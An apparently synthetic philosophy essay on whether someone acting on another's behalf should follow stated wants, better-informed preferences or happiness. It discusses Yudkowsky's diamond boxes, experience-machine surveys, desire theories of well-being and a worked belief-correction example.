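# Idealised preferences and stated wants as guides to acting on people's behalf

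## What people ask for, what they want and what they would want

A helper is any person, institution or machine that chooses an action on someone else's behalf, such as a friend doing the shopping, a doctor, a government or a computer program that carries out instructions. Helpers usually have a request to follow, and most of the time they do well to follow it. But when the request rests on a mistake or leaves out something the person cares about, the helper must choose between the person's *stated want* and an *idealised preference*. The stated want is what the person asks for, taken as given. The idealised preference is what the person would prefer under better conditions, such as full information and careful reasoning. Philosophers face this choice in the theory of well-being, economists in the theory of rational choice, and AI researchers in deciding what a machine should do with an order.

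A small example comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a superintelligent machine should aim at. There are two boxes, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The helper knows that it is in box B. Yudkowsky lists a surprising number of things the helper could do: advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, simply hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his mistake and learn to choose boxes with more care. What does not satisfy Yudkowsky is the reply that Fred chose box A and got box A, so there is no problem. There is a problem, and he states it in four ways:

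1. Box A will disappoint Fred, and box B would have made him happier.
2. Fred will foreseeably come to regret choosing A, and would not have regretted choosing B.
3. What Fred wanted was the diamond. Box A came into it only through his guess.
4. Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

In the story as told, all four are true and favour box B, so the helper need not care which of them matters. If the story is changed slightly, they no longer all favour box B.

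If box A holds a good glass copy of a diamond and Fred never has it valued, he will stay delighted with it and feel no disappointment or regret. But he wanted a diamond and doesn't have one, and he would have chosen box B if he had known what the boxes held. Anyone who thinks Fred has missed something must think that more than his feelings is at stake, and the case against happiness as the target starts from that point.

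People can also be disappointed by a choice without regretting it. If box A is empty, Fred may sulk for a day but become a careful chooser of boxes, and in old age be so glad of the lesson that he does not wish he had chosen otherwise. Regret is also an awkward guide for a helper, because the helper can influence it. A helper who was good at consoling people could give them the wrong box every time, and they would not regret it.

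What Fred wants can also differ from what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Suppose he wants the thrill of finding it by guesswork. If he knew where it was, he would have nothing left to guess and might lose interest in the boxes altogether, so his choice would not show what he wants now. Philosophers call this kind of error the conditional fallacy. It consists in trying to learn about a thing by imagining it in circumstances that would change it. Jussi Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, gives the example of a squash player who cannot shake hands after a defeat without losing his temper and hitting his opponent. A fully rational version of the player would want to shake hands and could do so safely, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the actual player should try. One repair is to treat the rational version as an adviser and ask what he would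 want the hot-tempered man to do.

### Requests, choices and preferences

A request nearly always leaves out some of what the person wants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora wants a cup of tea, but she might protest that she has not got what she wanted if the tea is very stale, contains arsenic, or is brought by a robber. Nobody who asks for tea mentions these exclusions, so even a helper who means only to obey has to interpret the request.

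A *choice* is what a person does when there are alternatives, and it can mislead as easily as a request can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who declines the last piece of fruit, an apple, out of politeness. She would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. A host who saw only her refusal might conclude that Erna does not like apples.

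Wants themselves come in layers. To want something for its own sake is an *intrinsic desire*; to want it because one believes it leads to something else one wants is an *instrumental desire*. The two often occur together. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Fred's desire for box A is purely instrumental, and it will vanish as soon as he learns where the diamond is. (Not every derived want is a wish for a means. Someone who holds back from yelling at a drunk under the window, out of a desire to be civil, is already being civil by holding back.)

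An instrumental desire depends on a belief, which may be false. *Theorizing about desire* (2008) describes someone who mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. In ordinary speech, this person desires to eat the plastic apple, but this is not one of the desires it would be good for the person to fulfil. A theory of desire may be meant to capture how people talk, predict what they do or identify what benefits them, and what counts as a desire may depend on the purpose.

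A *preference*, unlike a desire, is a comparison. Someone can want both tea and coffee without ranking them, but preferring tea means ranking it above something else. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) distinguishes four of the word's everyday uses. His mother prefers yellow roses to red, meaning that she enjoys them more. A politician prefers one policy to another, meaning that she judges it superior. A hiring rule that gives preference to some group favours its members. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad is asking which she chooses. Hausman thinks that economists mostly do, and should, use the word to mean a judgement of superiority that takes in everything the person considers relevant, which he calls a total comparative evaluation.

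Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that the same preferences lead to different choices when beliefs differ. If he is right, watching what people choose is not enough to learn what they prefer. An observer who sees Fred point at box A, but doesn't know what Fred thinks is in it, can infer almost nothing about what he wants. People can also prefer an outcome without thinking it better for themselves. In Hausman's example, Abigail prefers that the Republicans regain the Senate while correctly believing that this will not affect her own interests.

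Hausman notes that whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on such things as the size of his dinner and the danger to his elegant suit. Suppose Jack forgets the suit and orders two scoops. His stated want is for two, but his idealised preference, the one he would have if he remembered the suit, may well be for one. This idealisation is tiny, and Jack would accept it at once. Philosophers disagree about how much further idealisation can go before the preference is no longer Jack's.

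### Pursuit and attraction

The word "want" is ambiguous in another way, which affects every attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour. Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, introduces this ambiguity with a story from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling longs for a walk in the country, but a deeply depressed acquaintance sends a note asking him to visit. He goes reluctantly, and says afterwards that he really wanted the walk and did not want to make the visit at all. A critic may answer that Gosling was free to take the walk and did not, so he must have wanted the visit more.

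Heathwood thinks that both are right, because they use "want" in different senses. In the behavioural sense, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it, and to want one thing more than another is to be disposed to choose it over the other. Nobody can voluntarily do something they do not want to do in this sense. In the other sense, to want something is to be genuinely attracted to it, to find it appealing and feel some enthusiasm for it. People often do things they do not want to do in this second sense. Warren Quinn imagined an extreme case of disposition without attraction, a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he need not like music, news or even the sound of a radio.

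According to Heathwood, only attraction bears on how well a person's life goes, so the man gains nothing from his radios. Economists and decision theorists tend to favour the behavioural sense, partly because choices are easier to measure than enthusiasm. Heathwood replies that being easy to measure does not make a theory of welfare true. That is fair, but choices are often the best evidence a helper has, and if Heathwood is right, they are evidence of the less important kind of wanting.

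### Three separate questions

What is good for Fred is a separate question from what he wants. Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person living it, and distinguish this from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes his division as standard even while arguing against it. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants, though they disagree about which wants count. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not merely because people want or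 enjoy them. The three views differ on the glass copy of the diamond. A hedonist can say that Fred is missing nothing as long as he stays pleased, a desire theorist will say that he lacks what he wanted, and an objective-list theorist may doubt that a diamond would have done him much good.

What is good for Fred, what Fred would want, and what a helper may do about it are three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. A case of Heathwood's brings this out. Two friends are down to the last slice of pizza, and both are dying for it. One of them tells a white lie, that she could not eat another thing, and lets her friend have it. Her craving lasts all evening, but she would do the same again, because she thinks it the right and selfless thing to do. She has made no mistake. More information would not change her mind. So her idealised preference, like her actual one, is that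 her friend should eat the slice, while the better outcome for her, in Heathwood's view, is to eat it herself. If that were not so, her act would have cost her nothing and there would be little selfless about it. (Heathwood allows that real people are more complicated. If she would enjoy her friend's pleasure, or feel guilty over taking the slice, giving it away may be best for her as well.)

If her host sees through the lie, putting the slice on her plate would be good for her but would defeat what she is trying to do. Most people would want the host not to do it. A theory of what is good for her could hardly support that judgement, since on that theory she would be better off with the slice.

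David Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to help people by promoting their well-being and who explains well-being by preferences. If everything a person prefers counts towards her well-being, deliberate self-sacrifice becomes impossible, since whatever she most prefers is by definition best for her. If only some of her preferences count, her well-being leaves out much of what matters to her. For example, she may care more about saving 10,000 acres of rain forest than about a boost to her career, and it is not obvious why someone acting on her behalf should consider only her career.

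Counting every preference also puts generous people at a disadvantage. Sobel borrows a case from Allan Gibbard in which Iago and Desdemona must share a cake. Iago wants all of it, while Desdemona wants an even split, only because it is fair. A helper who treats these as competing interests and splits the difference will give Iago three quarters and Desdemona one quarter. If Desdemona accepts this method and adjusts her preference to match, splitting the difference again leaves her an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on towards nothing. Sobel's remedy is to tell people how their answers will be combined with other people's, then let them decide which of their concerns should count. Desdemona answered honestly when she thought the question was how to divide the cake. Had she known that her answer would go into a compromise with Iago's, she would honestly have given a different one. Helpers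 therefore have a good reason to explain how they will use an answer before they ask for it. The remedy is not an account of what is good for Desdemona, and Sobel does not present it as one.

What is good for people is a separate question from what others may do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one could hold a highly élitist view of well-being and also support a strict ban on paternalism, which is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. Fred's boxes illustrate the same distinction. A helper can open both boxes or secretly move the diamond into box A, and either way Fred can end up with the diamond he wanted. Only opening the boxes lets him choose knowing the facts. Many people will feel that there is something wrong with the secret switch. If there is, it lies in how the helper treated Fred, since he has lost nothing else.

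Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks ways for a machine to interpret instructions, from what users know they mean up to what they would say if they were as smart as the machine. If the machine predicts that some further fact might change the user's mind, Arbital recommends warning the user rather than acting on the predicted answer, unless there is strong reason to trust the prediction. Yudkowsky is stricter about friends. He thinks a friend should not act on a guess about what Fred would want beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky mentions parents and children as an exception, and he does not apply the rule to machines with the powers of a genie, which he thinks need different precautions.

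## Why aim at what people want rather than at their happiness

A helper who could keep Fred delighted with the glass copy would never need to find him a diamond. Anyone who thinks that this helper would be letting Fred down can argue as follows:

1. People want some things other than their own experiences.
2. A helper who supplies only the experiences leaves those wants unmet.
3. So happiness alone is the wrong thing for a helper to aim at.

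The first premise is a factual claim about people, which philosophers have tested on students and online volunteers with mixed results. The second is nearly true by definition. The conclusion also assumes that an unmet want counts against the helper even if the person never notices. A hedonist can accept both premises and reject this assumption.

### A pill and a machine

The futurist Greg Stock once argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky, who tells the story in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock replied that scientific work could not compete because the pills would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be true and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Stock seemed surprised, which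 Yudkowsky had not expected.

Stock assumed that the fun is the reason for doing science. Yudkowsky answers that an action can regularly produce something without that being its only purpose. A writer who takes ibuprofen for a headache may want to stop the pain for its own sake and also to get on with the writing. To show that every want comes down to happiness, one would have to show that people's choices aim at nothing else, not just that happiness is usually their most important result. Yudkowsky adds that if people wanted only a warm glow for themselves, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anyone else's happiness except as a means to that glow.

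He still thinks people's experience matters, and says he would not value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. In science, he values a real discovery together with somebody's joy in it, and the pill provides only the joy. For the same reason, it would disturb him if people fell in love with mindless characters in a simulated world, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people reach a good outcome by their own efforts or because somebody secretly arranged it, and he thinks this matters a great deal when the helper is powerful enough to adjust people's lives without their knowledge.

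The philosopher Robert Nozick posed a similar choice in 1974. Suppose that "superduper neuropsychologists" could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your head. Would you plug in? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers his 1989 version, which closes some loopholes. In that version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everybody can have one, so nobody has to stay outside to help others, and users forget that they plugged in. Nozick expected most people to refuse. For decades many philosophers took the refusal as a refutation of hedonism, and Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) lists more than two dozen authors who stated or implied that it was a knockdown argument. If the argument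 works, it also threatens every other theory on which only states of mind can make a life go well, because the machine can produce any state of mind.

### Asking people to choose

When Weijers put Nozick's 1974 case to first-year students in August 2012, 66 out of 79 (84%) chose reality, but many gave weak reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the refusers ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would not work properly. Another 9% said it would be depressing to come out of the machine every two years, as users do in the 1974 version. Some cited responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside. Guido Löhr tested philosophers on several versions of the case in 2018 and found them only slightly more consistent than other people.

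People might also refuse Nozick's offer because accepting means giving up the only life they know, whatever they think of machines. Felipe De Brigard reversed the offer. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that by mistake you have spent your whole life in an experience machine, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

De Brigard put this to undergraduates who had not studied philosophy, with 24 students for each version. When the story gave no information about life outside, 54% chose to return to reality. The share was 13% when real life meant a maximum-security prison in West Virginia and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each student accounts for about four percentage points, so the difference between the Monaco version and the version with no information is one student.

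De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, explains the results by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites experiments in which psychologists found this bias in a more ordinary choice. Students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could freely swap it for the other. Chance should have left about half of them with the thing they liked less, yet only about 10% swapped. If people favour their present lives in the same way, they will choose to stay wherever they think they already are, inside the machine or outside it. De Brigard concludes that the usual refusal to plug in is no evidence that people value being in touch with reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds this view, adds aversion to risk as a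 further cause, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

Status quo bias cannot explain all of De Brigard's own results. The status quo was the same in the prison and Monaco versions, so the gap between 13% and 50% must come from how people judged the life they were offered. And in the version with no information, 13 of 24 students said they would leave everything familiar for a reality they knew nothing about, though status quo bias would have pushed them to stay.

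Reversing the offer also shifts the bias instead of removing it, since the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers tried to remove it with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there, and he must now choose permanently between the machine and reality. Weijers asked respondents to ignore the effects on family, friends and society and say what was the best thing for Boris to do for himself. Of about 80 students, 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's case.

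Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, later divided this difference of roughly 40 points into three parts. Giving Boris his half-and-half past accounted for 12 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and removing distractions from the story for 16. The half-and-half past had made a similar difference in an earlier run, in which 75 of 124 students chose the machine with it and 45 of 93 without it. Weijers meant the use of a stranger, like the half-and-half past, to weaken status quo bias, but even if that bias explains both 12-point effects, the remaining 16 points have some other cause. He concludes that the Boris case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only states of mind matter.

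Boris's life in the machine would also be far more pleasant than his real one. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone who values both reality and pleasure could therefore still advise Boris to take the machine. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them (90%) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

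The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland anticipated this objection and replied that people who saw no difference between the lives should have split about evenly between the two boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. That seems a fair answer, but the result is easy to overrate, because someone who thinks there is a small chance that reality matters will choose it when they give up nothing for it. Rowland's respondents gave reality some weight, but we cannot tell from the study how much pleasure they would have given up for it.

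Some of what looks like attachment to the status quo may be attachment to particular people. In De Brigard's story, unplugging means losing everyone you know. Weijers tested this in 2018 with a machine that serves one person, with simulated company but no contact with real people. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% said that accepting would be the best thing for them. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% accepted. Reality seems much less appealing when the people you love are no longer in it. But the second group also had a hedonistic reason to plug in, since staying out would have been lonely.

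The first premise of the argument for wants is only that many people want some things besides experiences, and the experiments were rather strict for testing this. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for someone, not what anyone wants, and they told people to disregard family and friends. That instruction suits a test of hedonism, but a woman who refuses the machine because her children need her has the kind of want the premise is about. Even a stubborn attachment to one's own life, just because it is one's own, is a want for something other than pleasant experiences, although it might not survive much reflection.

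The experiments do count against the bolder claim that nearly everyone would choose reality, whatever they had to give up for it. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71% of people refused a short version of Nozick's machine, but when they replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, 53% were in favour of taking it. This is the closest anyone has come to testing Stock's prediction, and it suggests that many people would agree with Stock and many with Yudkowsky. A helper who aims at what people want can serve both, by giving Stock the pill and Yudkowsky a laboratory.

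### Getting what one wants and being no better off

Hedonists can grant all this and say that people are wrong about what is good for them. Most people want money, but it does not follow that money is good in itself, and the same goes for reality. Defenders of Nozick usually answer that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that it is valuable. The evidence of bias weakens this answer by providing a rival explanation. Matthew Silverstein offers another, that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire not to plug in. But people who refuse the machine knowingly turn down pleasure, so he has to suppose that an unconscious desire for it influences their choice.

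A desire theorist has a shorter answer. Satisfying Yudkowsky's wish to make real discoveries is already good for him, so the wish is not a clue to some further fact about the value of discovery. But some people do want to plug in, and a desire theorist must say that they would be better off in the tank. Most people who find the tank horrifying will find that hard to accept. For a helper, though, it seems right, or at least less bad than keeping people in a reality they don't care about when they want to enter the machine.

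People can also get what they want and be miserable. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Michael Plant describes an artist who is poor, wretched and repeatedly rejected by galleries. He could become an accountant and be happier, but he firmly judges that his life goes better as a painter. A hedonist will say he should become an accountant. People in cases like this have often misjudged how much they will enjoy what they want, but this artist knows how he feels. A desire theorist can point out that he presumably also wants not to be wretched, so his misery already counts against his life on this theory. He has weighed that desire against his desire to paint, and he prefers to paint.

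Parfit's case of addiction is harder to answer. Someone injects you with a drug, and from then on you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Doses are always available, and taking one is neither pleasant nor painful. If satisfying any strong desire makes a life go better, the drug has greatly improved yours, which is implausible. Heathwood's condition that only genuine attraction counts may exclude the craving, if it is merely a disposition to take the drug. Parfit suggests counting only *global* desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Most people do not want to be addicts, so on this view the drug does not make their lives better.

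Plant thinks that this repair creates a worse problem. He argues that a theory that counts only global desires is the same as the theory that well-being consists in satisfaction with one's life, since people judge how their lives are going by comparing them with how they want them to go. He calls this subjectivism, meaning that each person decides what makes their life go well. If that is so, anybody can have a perfect life by deciding that it is perfect. Plant reports that he has decided to judge his own life as going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case subjectivism is true. The philosopher Wayne Sumner requires that the judgement rest on correct information and that nobody has manipulated the person into it. But a person who meets both conditions can still decide to be fully satisfied because Paris is the capital of France.

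Plant's other objection concerns creatures that cannot judge their lives as a whole. If you set your dog on fire, he says, subjectivists must hold that you have not reduced its well-being, because it has none to reduce. It does not help to imagine the dog clever enough to judge its life, because the cleverer animal would be judging a different life. If well-being were happiness for animals and satisfaction for people, then at some point in human ancestry a parent had one kind of well-being and its child, hardly any cleverer, had the other.

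These are good objections to subjectivism, but they are weaker against the argument about helpers. Plant himself allows that nobody gets a holiday in Tahiti by deciding to have had one, and that animals have plenty of desires that can't be satisfied that way either. The dog wants the burning to stop, and that is enough for a helper who aims at wants. Plant does show that a helper should be wary of aiming at people's *verdicts* on their lives, since, as he remarks, it would be quicker to go round encouraging everybody to feel satisfied than to make anybody richer.

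### Preferences that are not about oneself

Another case of Parfit's suggests that some of a person's wants have nothing to do with their own good. You meet a stranger on a train who is on his way to cancer treatment. You strongly want him to recover, but you never see or hear of him again. Later he dies. A desire theorist seems forced to say that his death makes your life go worse, even though it never affects anything you experience. Many people find this hard to believe.

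Desire theorists can reply in two ways. They can count only desires about one's own life, which excludes the desire about the stranger, although Plant adjusts the case so that you have also decided your life will be more satisfactory if he recovers. Or they can say, as Heathwood once did, that well-being consists in *believing* that one is getting what one wants. On this view, if you go on hoping that the stranger recovered, his death does not make you worse off. But the experience machine can produce such beliefs too, so anyone who gives the second reply can no longer make the objection to the machine.

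A third option is for the helper to agree that the stranger's recovery would do nothing for you, but help him anyway because you want it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether benevolence should follow a being's preferences in this way or its welfare. Suppose a helper can either send Carlsmith on a luxury cruise or add 5% to the chance that humanity will one day build a utopia, which he will never see. He asks for the second, and would be furious if the helper sent him on the cruise for his own sake. In another of his cases, a benefactor can give five units of pleasure each to Bob and Sally, or nine to Sally alone. A benefactor who counts only pleasure will give them five each, even though Bob and Sally both want Sally to have the nine and would still want it after any amount of reflection.

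Carlsmith sees something domineering in this kind of help. He thinks it is most awkward for people who believe that nothing is valuable independently of what somebody values, because they can't claim to be giving Bob and Sally what is *really* good for them, only what they themselves like people to have. Some people he has met go as far as thinking that, side effects aside, they would be morally obliged to push him into an experience machine against his will, and he thinks they should stay well away from him.

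Yet Carlsmith does not conclude that a helper should satisfy every preference. He would happily add a tennis ball to a distant box for a man who longed for the number of balls in it to be even. He is much less willing to work for a machine with no feelings that pursues paperclips, though it is not clear why feelings should matter if preferences are what count. Or suppose that a vast number of sadists, scattered across the universe, all want someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. With enough sadists, a helper who adds up preferences must let the suffering go ahead, which Carlsmith refuses to do. He accepts that his help will always reflect his own view of what is worth giving, but he tries to lean heavily towards what the other person wants, so he would give an Xbox to a boy who preferred it to a guide to wildflowers.

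### Human wants and great suffering

Carlsmith's sadists are imaginary, but real people who are not sadists can also want things that allow suffering. Brian Tomasik's *CEV* raises this objection to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. Tomasik cares above all about preventing suffering. Many people want nature left free from human interference, which means leaving wild animals to suffer as they do now. Some would like to fill the universe with life regardless of what that life is like, or to create new universes in a laboratory because it would be cool. Others believe that sinners should burn for ever. Tomasik hopes that some of these wishes would disappear if people understood what they involved, but he does not expect all of them to, since people have thought long and hard about abortion and still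 disagree. He thinks a machine that was indifferent to human values and turned everything into paperclips might even result in less suffering than one that carried out humanity's wishes.

Readers of Tomasik's article answered that people who would be tortured want to avoid it far more than anyone else wants it to happen, so the cruel wishes should be outweighed. This may well be true of the torture of humans, but it doesn't protect wild animals, because only human wishes are counted. Tomasik asks why only living humans should be included, and observes that whoever decides whom to include has already put their own values into the result. Counting animals' wishes too would meet much of his complaint while keeping wants as the target, since a gazelle has a strong interest in not being eaten alive and wants to get away.

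A helper who aimed at the happiness of every creature that can feel would not need to make this correction, which is a real advantage. But such a helper would also permit great suffering whenever it produced enough pleasure elsewhere, so Tomasik would have reason to object to that too. His underlying complaint is that neither target gives suffering the special weight he does, and another reader pointed out that most people will probably never share that weighting. Tomasik has since become more sympathetic to the spirit of Yudkowsky's proposal. He still worries about what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be, but thinks that people with different values do better to compromise than to risk getting nothing they want.

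## Wants that rest on mistaken beliefs

A helper who aims at what people want still has to decide which wants to act on, since some rest entirely on a mistake. Fred's wish for box A is an easy case because learning a single fact would correct him. But people can also be wrong about what they are asking for, how they will feel once they have it, their own bodies and characters, or what God requires of them. How much of a want remains after correction depends a good deal on which kind of mistake produced it.

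### What people get wrong

The most familiar mistakes are about the means to an end. On the online forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to drink from the glass on the table because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. He doesn't want to drink bleach, and will be grateful to anyone who stops him. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives a milder example. Ahmed wants to catch the 7pm train and believes that he must leave home at 6, though 6.30 would be early enough. He would rather spend the extra half-hour at home, so leaving at 6 is a poor choice by his own standards. If nobody tells him, he will catch his train and never learn that he could have left later.

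A person can also know how to get something but be wrong about what it is like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. In Sobel's view, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get. This is what people mean when they say afterwards that they did not "really" want something, though Sobel allows that one can also sensibly say she does want to marry him. Her friends have a harder job than Fred's helper, who can check by opening a box, because they have no such easy way to find out what the marriage would be like.

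People can also be wrong about how things will feel. Psychologists call predicting this *affective forecasting*. Sobel supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. He may have no false beliefs about pineapple. He lacks the desire because he doesn't know how it tastes, so a helper who searched his existing wants for errors would not find this one. The opposite mistake is to want something badly until it arrives. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, describes a sleepless man who watches infomercials until he wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. By the time it arrives, he will probably have stopped wanting it.

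The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that people in such cases need a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what having the thing would be like. Facts alone may not provide this forecast. Sobel compares the problem to finding out which ice cream somebody likes best. Instead of handing over a list of ingredients, a careful tester would have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were equally hungry for each, and change the order.

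Some wants rest on mistaken beliefs about oneself. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes a man who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He is right about the pie and right that he would enjoy eating it. Similarly, a man who buys a year's gym membership may know everything about the gym and be wrong only about how often he will go.

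Finally, people have beliefs about history, politics and religion that support many of their wants at once. These beliefs are often harder to check than a belief about what is in a glass, and people are much less willing to give them up.

A want can harm someone without resting on a mistaken belief. Heathwood's dental patient knows that he needs the drilling and will be worse off in the long run without it, but he still does not want it. Giving him more information will not help, because he already understands what is at stake.

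### Changing the beliefs and keeping the values

*Belief correction* means keeping a person's values fixed, replacing their false beliefs with true ones, and working out what they would then choose. Yudkowsky describes it as something a machine could compute, in a comment on the essay by crazy88. He compares the problem to writing a chess program. A philosophy student might advise the programmer to have it make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones that will not turn out badly. This is true and useless. The programmer needs something a computer can check, such as whether a position counts as a win. Telling a machine to give people what they would want if they were wise has the same defect until somebody spells out a procedure. Yudkowsky's procedure is roughly this:

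1. Watch the person and build a model that accurately predicts what they will choose.
2. Separate what the model says the person ultimately values from what it says they believe.
3. Take out the person's beliefs and put in the machine's own.
4. Run the decision again.

An accurate model of the thirsty man predicts that he will drink the bleach he mistakes for water. If the machine replaces his belief in the model with its own information about what is in the glass, the model predicts that he will choose water, because water is what he values.

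Decision theory supplies the arithmetic. The expected value of an option is the value of each outcome it might lead to, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, and added up:

EV(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × V(outcome)

Correcting a person's beliefs changes the probabilities, P, but not the values, V. Suppose a patient values a cure at 100. She believes that drug A cures 80% of patients, but it cures only 30%. Drug B cures 60% but gives everyone side effects, which she values at −20.

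| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| With the patient's beliefs | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 |
| With the true cure rates | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 |

She asks for A, but with her beliefs corrected she would choose B, without anyone telling her what to care about. Another patient may have the same false belief but dislike the side effects more, taking 35 off the value of B and leaving it worth only 25 to him. He should still have A after the correction. A doctor who tells him that anyone who knew the facts would choose B is also making a judgement about what he should care about.

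The calculation uses the helper's beliefs, which may also be false. B is worth 40 to the first patient, so A is better for her whenever its true cure rate is above 40%. Suppose the doctor says 30% and the truth is 50%. The doctor is wrong by 20 points and she was wrong by 30. Yet her mistake would have done no harm, while the doctor's correction leads her to choose B, worth 40, over A, worth 50. Yudkowsky has in mind a machine far more intelligent than the person it is helping, but a human helper who is only somewhat better informed can make things worse.

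It is also hard to say what counts as a belief. If the patient has never had the side effects, her figure of 20 is partly a guess about how bad they will feel, and she might mind them as much as the second patient does. If the helper treats the 20 as a false belief and corrects it, B falls to 25 and A wins by 30 to 25. If the helper treats it as one of her values and leaves it alone, B wins by 40 to 30. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the 20 is a belief or a value. Yudkowsky himself expects that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting a consistent set of values out of it would not be simple. Telling errors from values by watching what people do is itself a research problem.

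The calculation also doesn't predict what a person will say once they learn the truth, because new facts can change what people care about. Someone might visit a slaughterhouse, for example, and come home caring about pigs. Greaves and Lederman note that theorists disagree about whether idealised preferences can reflect such changes. Some require an idealised preference to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others allow those values to change, provided that they really would change under the right conditions. Belief correction follows the stricter view, which makes it cautious but means it can give a different answer from informing the person and asking again.

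### Do mistakes spoil only instrumental desires?

The thirsty man and the patient are both wrong about how to get something, and their desire for the thing itself is in good order. This has suggested to some philosophers that there is no need to imagine a better-informed self at all. Their reasoning can go like this:

1. False beliefs lead people astray only by giving them the wrong instrumental desires.
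2. What is good for a person depends on their intrinsic desires, not on their instrumental ones.
3. So their actual intrinsic desires, together with the facts about what would satisfy them, settle what is good for them.

Sobel attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Donald Hubin. When someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes this as a sign that she never intrinsically desired it. On this account, the woman with the sweetheart may have wanted a happy marriage all along and been wrong about whom to marry. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, also holds that actual desires are enough, and argues that we should not discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. According to Heathwood, Murphy does not accept that there are instrumental desires.

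Heathwood gives an example that supports leaving instrumental desires out. Someone wants it to snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good. Another of his examples counts against leaving them out. A father who sees straight A's on his son's report card seems to have received something good, though he may have wanted them only as a means to something else.

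The claim that mistakes affect only instrumental desires is harder to defend, because an intrinsic desire can also depend on a false belief. The man with the allergy wants to eat cherry pie for its own sake, but he would probably stop wanting to if he knew what it would do to him.

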